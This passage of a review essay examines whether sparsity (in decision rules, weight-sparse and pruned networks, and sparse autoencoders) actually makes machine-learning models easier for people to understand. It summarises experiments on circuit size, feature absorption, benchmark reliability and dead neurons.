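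Piltaver and colleagues and Fürnkranz and colleagues both report that in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, larger models led to worse accuracy, speed and confidence. Freitas appears to have been mistaken about this experiment. Without it, the case that people find larger models more understandable rests mainly on the labour data and the preferences of doctors, all of which concern what people say about models rather than what they can do with them.

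### Why people can prefer models that are harder to use

A short rule takes less work to apply, and a long one can look as if it has more evidence behind it. Nothing prevents both from being true of the same pair of rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues give two rules for identifying poisonous mushrooms that fit their data almost equally well:

| Conditions | Poisonous mushrooms covered | Edible mushrooms covered |
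|---|---|---|
| Foul odour | 2,160 | 0 |
| White veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a stalk that is silky above the ring | 2,192 | 0 |

The first rule would almost certainly score higher in a test of comprehensibility, because a person has to check one thing instead of five. The second might score higher for plausibility, because it reads more like an entry in a field guide. Neither test would show that people had understood the rules correctly. Someone might find the second rule very convincing but read its "and" as "or", and then throw away any mushroom with a white veil. A person who applies the first rule correctly might still conclude that mushrooms are safe if they don't smell foul. Another 1,152 poisonous mushrooms in the same data have no foul odour, and the program needed a separate rule, about buff-coloured gills, to identify them.

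More detail can also help people understand a system, not just persuade them. Lage and colleagues describe a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. A person who sees only the rule that applied to them can use that rule, but has little basis for predicting what the system will do for someone else. An explanation that is large enough for one task may therefore be too small for another, even when researchers measure people's performance rather than their opinions.

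### How far the results apply

The experimenters usually had to choose between control and realism. Lage and colleagues used aliens so that everyone would start with the same knowledge, and Fürnkranz and colleagues chose subjects that most people can't judge. These choices make it easier to isolate the effect of length, but they also remove the prior knowledge that mattered so much to the neurologists, and that a doctor or loan officer would use to decide whether a model made sense. Participants also faced no consequences if a model was wrong, and crowd workers who are paid a fixed amount for each task have a reason to like whatever is quickest. Lage and colleagues suggest that this incentive may be why their participants' satisfaction tracked their speed so closely.

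The models were also tiny. No tree in Piltaver and colleagues' survey had more than 11 leaves, and no set of rules in the alien experiments had more than ten lines, not counting definitions. Lage and colleagues point out that hardly anyone doubts a tree with five nodes is easier to understand than one with 5,000, so the lack of large models may not matter for that comparison. It matters more for an analyst choosing between a tree with 30 leaves and one with 60. Both are too large to take in at a glance, so people might just follow the path for the case in front of them instead of trying to understand the whole tree. If so, the number of leaves would matter less than it did in the survey, and the depth of the path would matter more.

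## Neural networks with few weights

Neural networks are far larger than any model in those experiments, so a person still can't read one after most of its weights are removed. A network with 100 million weights, for example, still has a million after losing 99% of them. Researchers who study sparse networks therefore ask whether people can understand a single weight, neuron or circuit, which is a small set of parts that can reproduce one of the network's behaviours on its own.

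Pruning, one of the two main ways to get weight sparsity, takes a trained network and sets many of its weights to zero. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. A newer rule called Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the usual size of its input, and removes the weights with the smallest products. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input is usually about 0.1, while another weight is 0.2 and its input is usually about 2. The products are 0.05 and 0.4, so Wanda would remove the first weight before the second, while magnitude pruning would do the opposite. Pruning usually lowers accuracy, so researchers then finetune the network by training the remaining weights a little more.

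The alternative is to hold most of the weights at zero during training, so the network must learn its task with few connections. Networks trained this way provide the strongest evidence that sparse weights help interpretability, while most of the contrary evidence comes from pruned networks.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse language models. A transformer predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called channels, which its layers read from and write to. Attention heads copy information from one token to another, and neurons process each token separately. In an ordinary, dense transformer, each neuron connects to every channel, so the network can spread one concept over many neurons and use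 each neuron for many concepts. Gao and colleagues hoped that a network with few connections would have to keep concepts separate.

They trained their models on Python code as follows:

1. Start with a dense transformer and update its weights in the standard way.
2. After every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero.
3. Reduce the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of training, until it reaches the target. The sparsest models keep about 1 weight in 1,000.
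4. Throughout the network, also limit activations, so that only about a quarter are non-zero at any one time.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. To find a circuit for a task, they gave every node in the network an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value (mean ablation), so it no longer carries information about the input.

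An optimiser sets the switches to minimise the task error plus a constant times the number of nodes left on, much as sparse regression penalises the number of coefficients. The researchers usually accepted the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They measured the circuit's size by counting its edges, the non-zero weights between its nodes.

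Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges at any given level of error on the tasks. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance, so those nodes were necessary.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

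A circuit for brackets is a better test of understanding because the researchers used it to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with all its nodes switched on. The researchers also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

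### What sparse training costs

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes circuits smaller and prediction better. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training for longer also improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger.

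Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the more flexible circuits that can handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model.

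They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This is preliminary evidence that the two models represent some of the same things.

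### Single weights and active neurons

Circuits depend on the researcher choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead tested single weights on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found where in the text this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. For example, a rule might be that the current token is 200, 201, 202 or a similar number.

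A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the added error, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. Rules that applied to more than half the text didn't count. The researchers then repeated the test on ten new samples of text, and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its rule reliably held up:

| Model | Non-zero weights that passed |
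|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

The two story models make the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in sparsity. Part of the gap arises because removing one weight from a dense model usually changes very little, so there is little for the rule to describe. Most of the sparse models' weights also failed the test. A rule that describes when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

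A network can also have sparse activations but dense weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by a member of the OpenAI team, distinguishes both activation and weight sparsity from circuit sparsity, in which most features are not connected to each other. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if one counts the network's own neurons and channels as its features.

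Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested activation sparsity by training a small language model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output for any one token. The researchers had a language model describe what activates each of 100 neurons, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new examples:

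| Model | Average share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.500 |
| Dense model with equal loss | 0.605 |
| Dense model with equal width | 0.667 |
| Model with sparse activations | 0.866 |

The dense model with as many neurons scored only 0.667, so width explains little of the difference. Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits that reproduce the model's prediction for a single prompt. In 14 of 15 cases they found one with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. These circuits explain less than OpenAI's, each of which has to work for every example of a task.

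### Pruned image networks

Earlier studies of pruned image networks did not find the same benefit. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, repeatedly pruned ResNet-50 and counted how many of 2,048 units responded to a recognisable concept. A unit counted if the parts of images that strongly activated it overlapped enough with the parts that people had labelled as, say, a dog or a kitchen. The number of such units stayed about the same until only 17% of the weights were left, then fell as accuracy fell.

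von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used another network, GoogLeNet, and an automated score for how well example images reveal what activates a unit. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, or practically nothing. Some networks scored well even though pruning had reduced their accuracy to 0.1%, so the score clearly doesn't show whether anyone can understand how a network gets its answers right.

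Both studies examined units one at a time. A pruned network could still have simpler circuits, because a decision might depend on fewer units even if each unit was as hard to understand as before.

### A direct test of pruning

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested this possibility on DeiT-III, a transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang pruned it to 70% and 90% sparsity, mainly with the Wanda method, and finetuned the pruned models. Accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the original 83.7% at 70% sparsity but fell to about 62% at 90%.

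Finetuning changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned a dense copy in the same way. A measure of how well single neurons distinguish a class fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.791 in the finetuned model with 70% sparsity, and to 0.773 in the finetuned dense model. Finetuning therefore caused the drop, and pruning slightly reduced it.

Pruning made the weights more modular. Zhang divided the neurons of each layer into groups with strong internal connections and measured how much connection strength crossed between groups. The modularity gap is how much lower this measure is than in a network with the same weights in shuffled positions. The gap was 0.27 for both dense models, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%.

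To find out whether decisions had also become simpler, Zhang extracted circuits for 100 classes, such as American alligator. Each circuit had to match the model's own decisions about whether an image belonged to the class, rather than the correct labels. The method otherwise resembled OpenAI's, with a switch for each of 74,160 nodes and a penalty on the number left on.

A circuit can be small just because it reproduces the model badly, so Zhang compared circuits at matched fidelity. For each class, Zhang measured how well each model's circuit agreed with the full model beyond chance, then trimmed every circuit until it just reached the lowest score. For alligators, the dense model's circuit scored 0.72 and the lowest-scoring circuit 0.68, so Zhang trimmed the dense circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

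| Measure | Dense | 70% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, % of all nodes | 15.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Average circuit, % of the model's remaining weights | 22.8 | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| Nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

The pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than the dense models', and their circuits for different classes were no more separate. In a comparison of only the dense models and one 70%-sparse model, finetuning alone increased circuit size by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58.

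The average circuit in the dense model contains 22.8% of the model's weights. At 70% sparsity, the average circuit contains 24.2% of the 30% of weights that remain, or 7.3% of the original number. The circuit therefore has about a third as many weights as the dense one, and at 90% sparsity it has about a ninth as many. Reductions of this size are what one would expect from removing weights throughout the model.

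To test whether these circuits were artefacts of the search, Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% without finetuning it, which cut its accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the probability the model gave to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

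The evidence that pruning doesn't make circuits smaller is stronger than the evidence that it makes them larger. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 percentage points, but for the DeiT-III models pruned with Wanda, the increase was under one point. For one of those models, at 90% sparsity, the increase was no longer clear when Zhang replaced nodes with their values on other images instead of their average values. No setting Zhang tried gave a clear decrease. A circuit with 15% of the 74,160 nodes still has about 11,000, too many for anyone to read, whether or not the model was pruned.

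### What could reconcile the results

Zhang suggests that a network trained to be sparse can learn a computation that suits few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation learned with many. Magnitude pruning and Wanda both remove weights without regard to which class each weight is used for, so there is no particular reason for either to simplify the computation for individual classes.

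Two other findings support this explanation. Zhang cites a study by Golechha and colleagues in which image networks trained to be modular did have smaller class circuits. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) got smaller circuits from trained dense language models by rewriting their weights instead of deleting them. They replace a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, which creates new units between the inputs and outputs, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. For models that matched the original equally well, these circuits needed fewer edges and units than circuits from competing methods. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix.

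Frankle and Bau's experiment complicates the explanation. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and trained the network again. The network learned most of its task with few weights, but its units became no easier to interpret. But they didn't measure circuits, and their networks were much less sparse than OpenAI's. A neuron with 2,000 possible inputs would keep about 200 at 90% sparsity, but about 2 if only 1 weight in 1,000 remained.

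The researchers also counted different things, which may explain part of the conflict. OpenAI's 16-fold figure is based on edges, which are scarcer in a sparse network even if the number of nodes stays the same. But *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison using node counts, on models trained on short stories, and still mostly found smaller circuits in sparse models.

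| Study | How the model became sparse | Parts counted | Behaviour | Circuits in the sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Training | Edges | Simple choices in Python code | About 16 times smaller |
| Drori | Training | Nodes | Choosing a pronoun or punctuation mark | Smaller for pronouns, mixed for punctuation |
| Yan and colleagues | Rewriting trained weights | Edges and units | Simple language tasks | Smaller than with competing methods |
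| Zhang | Pruning | Nodes | Recognising a class of image | Slightly larger |

The tasks differ too. Closing a string takes only one fact about the opening mark, but recognising alligators in photographs probably takes many facts about shape, texture and background. The advantage of sparse training may shrink on less artificial tasks. In Drori's punctuation task, which used real sentences from the stories, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. Since the pruned networks were all image models and the networks trained to be sparse were all language models, these studies can't separate the effects of pruning, the type of data and the difficulty of the task. Zhang proposes training the same image transformer with sparse weights from the start, which would help separate them.

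Some dense models may not need sparse training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

### Evidence of interpretability or its definition

Gao and colleagues label circuit size "interpretability" on their graphs. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, its summary for general readers, that setting more weights to zero "reduces capability but increases interpretability". If interpretability just means having small circuits, this is the identity claim applied to circuits.

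However, the finding isn't true by definition, because a network with few weights doesn't necessarily have small circuits. Zhang's pruned models have few weights but still use many nodes for every decision. The step from small circuits to understanding is unproven. Gao and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that circuit size is "only a proxy" and doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability.

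To check the proxy, they spent about a day on each of three circuits, all from sparse models and chosen because they looked simple. Their correct predictions about long lists show that they understood the bracket circuit. But three favourable cases can't show how closely size tracks understanding. A better test would score researchers' predictions about new inputs for circuits of many sizes, from both sparse and dense models, much as Piltaver and colleagues did with decision trees.

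Even a circuit that people understand perfectly may not be what the model uses. Drori tested the extraction method on a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. No sensible model completes sentences this way, but the method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did so with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size partly distinguished the real behaviour from the invented one.

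Other circuits gave the right answers by relying on a pattern in the examples used to find them. In one task, the correct pronoun matched the first of two people in a sentence, and in those examples the second person was always of the opposite sex. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second person. When both people were of the same sex, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

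Pruned circuits can be small partly because transformers rescale activations to a standard size. With most nodes switched off, this rescaling amplifies those that remain, so a few nodes can have the effect that many have together in the full model. When Drori froze the rescaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. Zhang limited the same effect, and reports that without this limit, pruned circuits can look smaller than dense ones.

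These problems weaken the evidence from OpenAI's circuits but don't overturn it. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's method of setting them to their average values, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Drori attributes the problems to the extraction method, not to sparse training. Nobody has yet shown whether the 16-fold difference would hold under a stricter method.

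Circuit size may still be more reliable than the identity of a circuit's parts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from dense and sparse models trained to choose the next step in a logical proof. The method of comparison strongly affected whether two models appeared to share a circuit. The most important attention heads overlapped a great deal under a fixed rule for breaking ties, but much less when the researchers broke ties at random. By contrast, ranking differently trained models by circuit size gave the same order across repeated extractions.

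### The dispute over training for interpretability

Some researchers doubt that choosing a constraint such as sparsity in advance can make a network interpretable. The LessWrong post *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability* argues this in a dialogue. One character proposes building networks out of decision trees. The narrator replies that people have already tried this with random forests and got a mess that nobody could read at a glance. Another character proposes sparsity penalties. The narrator agrees that the world contains a lot of sparsity, but asks what evidence supports applying this particular penalty to these particular parts of the network.

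The argument is that the world has its own natural concepts, and that guessing them is like drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. Small changes won't fix a wrong map. Similarly, a researcher who chooses the wrong constraint will see only a mess, which shows that the guess was wrong but not how to improve it.

A member of the OpenAI team took the post as a veiled attack on the weight-sparse paper, which the post's author denied. The team member replied that researchers had already made progress with crude guesses. Sparse autoencoders assume only that features are rarely active. If the post were right, they might have found only random sparse patterns, but their features seem closer to natural concepts than neurons are. Adding the assumption that features have few connections then simplified circuits that used to need a huge number of interconnected features. On this view,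 researchers can add one constraint at a time and keep those that help.

Another commenter argued that a weak constraint leaves the network nearly as messy as before, while a strong one severely limits it, as the 100- to 1,000-fold loss of efficiency shows. The OpenAI researcher thought this figure was pessimistic because the team had hardly tried to make training efficient. The researcher doubted that the method would ever match ordinary training, but argued that an interpretable model 100 times less efficient than frontier models, or about one GPT generation behind, would still be very valuable for research.

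A biologist in the same discussion had spent months making a language model of DNA more interpretable. The model developed many neurons with clear meanings, but not the expected ones. It had a group of neurons that each responded to one position in a known 22-letter DNA pattern, rather than one neuron for the whole pattern. The biologist learned more from measuring how similar the model's activations were to each other, which didn't require guessing their structure, and saw this as support for the post.

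Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can tell when a constraint has helped. If they judge only by circuit size, the nonsense task supports the post's pessimism, because they could keep shrinking circuits while describing the model less accurately. The prediction that long lists would confuse the model is better feedback, because it was about how the full model would behave on new inputs and would probably have failed if the circuit had been small but wrong.

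## Sparse features inside neural networks

Researchers have to train a weight-sparse transformer from scratch, which takes a lot of compute. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead works on an existing dense model. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and rewrites its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as a sum of features from a dictionary. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, but only a small number of them must be active at any one time.

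### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is represented by a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, instead of by a single neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

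- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron now changes whenever any of the three concepts is present, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. The concepts also interfere, since B on its own looks like a negative amount of A. This interference does little harm if few concepts are present at once, and a layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that barely interfere.

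Korznikov and colleagues produced this kind of mixing deliberately. They trained a dense layer to imitate the layer in their sparse model, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. In large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are enough neurons for every concept.

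### The loss, and what sparsity stands in for

An SAE has an encoder, which works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which adds the features up again. For an activation x, the basic version computes

- z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
- x̂ = W₂z + b₂
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

Here z lists the feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ.

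In the example above, A + B + C = 0, so an SAE with those three directions could reconstruct A either as A or as 2A + B + C. Both are exact, so only the penalty gives a reason to prefer one. It favours the description with a single active feature, because the strengths add up to 1 instead of 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that many dictionaries fit the activations equally well, and that sparsity helps to single one out if the underlying concepts really are rarely active.

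As in the lasso, L1 stands in for L0, which here counts the active features, and it also shrinks the strengths of the features that remain active. Barez and colleagues explain that the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly. Researchers also have to fix the length of each feature's direction. Otherwise, an SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Newer designs such as the Top-k SAE, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, avoid some of these problems.

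The loss used to train an SAE doesn't measure whether people can understand its features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers train SAEs on sparsity and reconstruction, which they can compute. It also gives an extreme case in which these quantities fail completely as a substitute for interpretability. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

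### Feature absorption

Real SAEs fail in a subtler way when one concept implies another. The word "short" always starts with S. An SAE could have one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short", and activate both on that word. But it could save an active feature by building "starts with S" into the "short" feature and leaving the general one silent:

| Word | Active with separate features | Active with absorption |
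|---|---|---|
| sun | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| short | "starts with S" and "short" | "short", which now includes "starts with S" |

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this on artificial data with known concepts. A general concept was present in 25% of cases, and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With separate features, the average number active for this pair is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. With absorption it is 0.25. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so absorption gives a lower loss, and the SAE they trained learned it. When the same concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Chanin and colleagues also prove that partial absorption lowers the loss in this set-up, so training can reach full absorption gradually.

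They then looked for absorption in SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for its language model Gemma-2-2B. In one of these SAEs, feature 6510 appears to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, is 0.81. But it doesn't activate on "short", where feature 1085 activates instead. The direction of feature 1085 contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as that of feature 6510, but feature 1085 is about five times as active, so it supplies a similar amount. Switching off feature 1085 severely damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

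Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts a case only if the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place.

People can understand the description "starts with S, except in 'short'", but only if they know about the exception, which the feature's most active examples don't reveal. Chanin and colleagues call a feature interpretable if it behaves as it appears to after inspection, and feature 6510 fails that standard. This gap matters most to anyone who wants to use a single feature to detect bias or deception. Chanin and colleagues don't object to splitting itself. Another SAE had one feature for words starting with a capital L and one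 for words starting with a lower-case l, and both behaved as they appeared to.

### Too few active features

Absorption depends on one concept implying another. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that correlation between concepts is enough to corrupt an SAE's features if the SAE is allowed to use too few of them at once.

Suppose concept B is present in half of the cases where concept A is present, and both have strength 1. Suppose also that the SAE can activate only A's feature. If that feature points only in A's direction, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, for an average of 0.5. If the SAE adds half of B's direction to the feature, the error is 0.25 in both cases. The mixed feature therefore reconstructs the data better, even though it describes A less accurately.

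Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average, and trained SAEs with different limits:

- With 11 active features, the SAE learned all 50 concepts correctly.
- With 5, every feature was a mixture. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the true concepts with the same limit had an error of 4.88.
- With 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct.

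Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features. At five active features, the correct dictionary would look much worse on such a plot than the wrong one. Negative correlations also cause problems. An SAE with too few active features may put a negative amount of "Harry Potter" into its feature for French poetry, because the two rarely occur together.

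Nobody knows how many features should be active in an SAE trained on a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested how well a few features could identify known concepts in over 100 tasks. Performance peaked at around 200 active features, whereas many public SAEs use fewer than 100. Since 200 is only 0.6% of the total, these results are evidence against making SAEs as sparse as possible, but not against sparsity itself.

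### Proxies compared with practical tests

Karvonen and colleagues checked how well the usual measures predict performance on other tests. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models and scored them in eight ways. The SAEs had dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features, with between 20 and 1,000 active at a time.

One type, the Matryoshka SAE, has nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones must reconstruct the activation on their own. This encourages the SAE to keep general features. Within the usual range of active features, it reconstructed activations slightly worse than some rivals, but it did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores but made absorption worse, though only slightly for the Matryoshka type.

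No single number of active features was best. Using fewer often improved interpretability scores, but using more improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, below the peak near 200 in *Sparse but Wrong*.

Some of the practical tests also turned out to be poor proxies. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's tests, partly with artificial data whose 16,384 concepts were known. One test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned an accidental association, such as between being a doctor and being male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features related to sex. A perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true concepts scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on another test, targeted probe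 perturbation, often got worse the longer an SAE trained.

Chanin advises against using either test. Both were among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, so the evidence for these SAEs now comes from the other three: absorption, identifying known concepts, and changing one fact without disturbing related ones. The two faulty tests aren't needed to support the broader finding that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably mean better features.

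### Automated interpretability scores

A dictionary with 65,000 features is too large to check by hand, so researchers score its features as Korznikov and colleagues scored single neurons. A language model describes what activates a feature, then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. The score is the share of correct predictions. Korznikov and colleagues tested each neuron on ten passages that activated it and ten that did not. This score comes closer to measuring interpretability than a count of active features does, because it depends on how well a description predicts behaviour. The method resembles asking a person to simulate a model, with a language model in the person's place.

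The choice of passages limits what the test can detect. A feature like 6510 would probably get the description "words starting with S". The active passages can't include "short", because the feature doesn't activate on it, and ten randomly chosen inactive passages are unlikely to include it either. The feature could therefore get a nearly perfect score even though it misses "short". The test also doesn't measure whether the model uses the feature. Because it scores features one at a time, it can't detect that a dictionary lacks an important concept or contains the same one twice.

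A more basic problem is that features can score highly even when the language model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that the features scored about as well as those from trained transformers. One likely reason is that even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can find features for particular words. Those features would be easy to describe, but they would reflect the text rather than anything the model had learned.

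The score can still be useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Korznikov and colleagues built a sparse model that scored well above a dense model of the same width trained on the same stories. This comparison supports sparse activations, although a high score alone would not.

The sparse model also allows a test with a known answer, because each layer's output is constructed as a sum of eight vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on this output with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. The true vectors had an average similarity of only 0.465 to their closest SAE features, where 1 is a perfect match in direction. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709 with the same sparsity, so the difference came from their training tasks.

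### Directions that are almost always active

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often learn different features. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features were shared between runs. If two dictionaries are equally sparse and reconstruct the activations equally well, a researcher can't use either measure to choose which one to interpret.

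In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan trace part of the problem to a single direction. In some models, a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9% of the variation along one direction. That direction can be built from sparse features in more than one way, so each run builds it differently. Of the 50 features that mattered most in one run, an average of 47 had no match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

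The same direction can make a poor reconstruction look excellent. Delisle and Tan found that an SAE could explain 99.96% of the total variation and still miss 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. If the SAE reproduced that direction perfectly, the remaining variation would be only about 0.12% of the total, so missing a third of it would barely lower the overall figure.

Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards, so that the SAE no longer has to give a sparse description of something that isn't sparse. In the affected models, two runs shared between 4% and 39.5% of their top 50 features before this change and between 73% and 99.5% after it. With the same number of active features, replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction also did up to 44% less damage to the model's performance.

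Other information may also be unsuited to sparse description. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features that are active on a large share of tokens, which researchers had often suspected were errors. Many of these features carried meaning, such as a token's position in the text. A model needs this kind of information on nearly every token, so a penalty on active features discourages representing it.

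### Dead neurons

Strong sparsity can also leave much of a dictionary unused. Barez and colleagues report that up to 10–50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may never or almost never activate. In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (March 2026), Roy, Misra and Singh argue that this "interpretability collapse" is intrinsic to sparsification.

They attached SAEs to a small network that compresses and reconstructs images, and gradually cut the number of active neurons from 500 to 50 out of 8,192. One set of images, dSprites, contains simple black-and-white shapes. The other, Shapes3D, contains coloured scenes. Roy and colleagues called a neuron dead if it was active on fewer than 0.1% of images. Before the cut, 1.2% of neurons were dead for dSprites and 4.8% for Shapes3D. They also tried an L1 penalty in place of the fixed limit:

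| Images | Dead with the 50 largest kept | Dead with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34.4% | 41.7% |
| Shapes3D | 62.7% | 90.6% |

Another 100 rounds of training reduced the share of dead neurons by almost nothing for dSprites and by only about three percentage points for Shapes3D. Reconstruction error stayed stable, so the problem could not be detected from it.

These results are good evidence that sparsity can waste capacity, but much weaker evidence that it destroys interpretability, because dead neurons aren't confusing and a person can ignore them. Roy and colleagues' count of neurons specialised in one property of the image, such as shape, is more relevant. But for dSprites they give the final number as 1,188 in one table and 328 in another. They also give 1,188 as the starting number, so it is unclear how many were lost.

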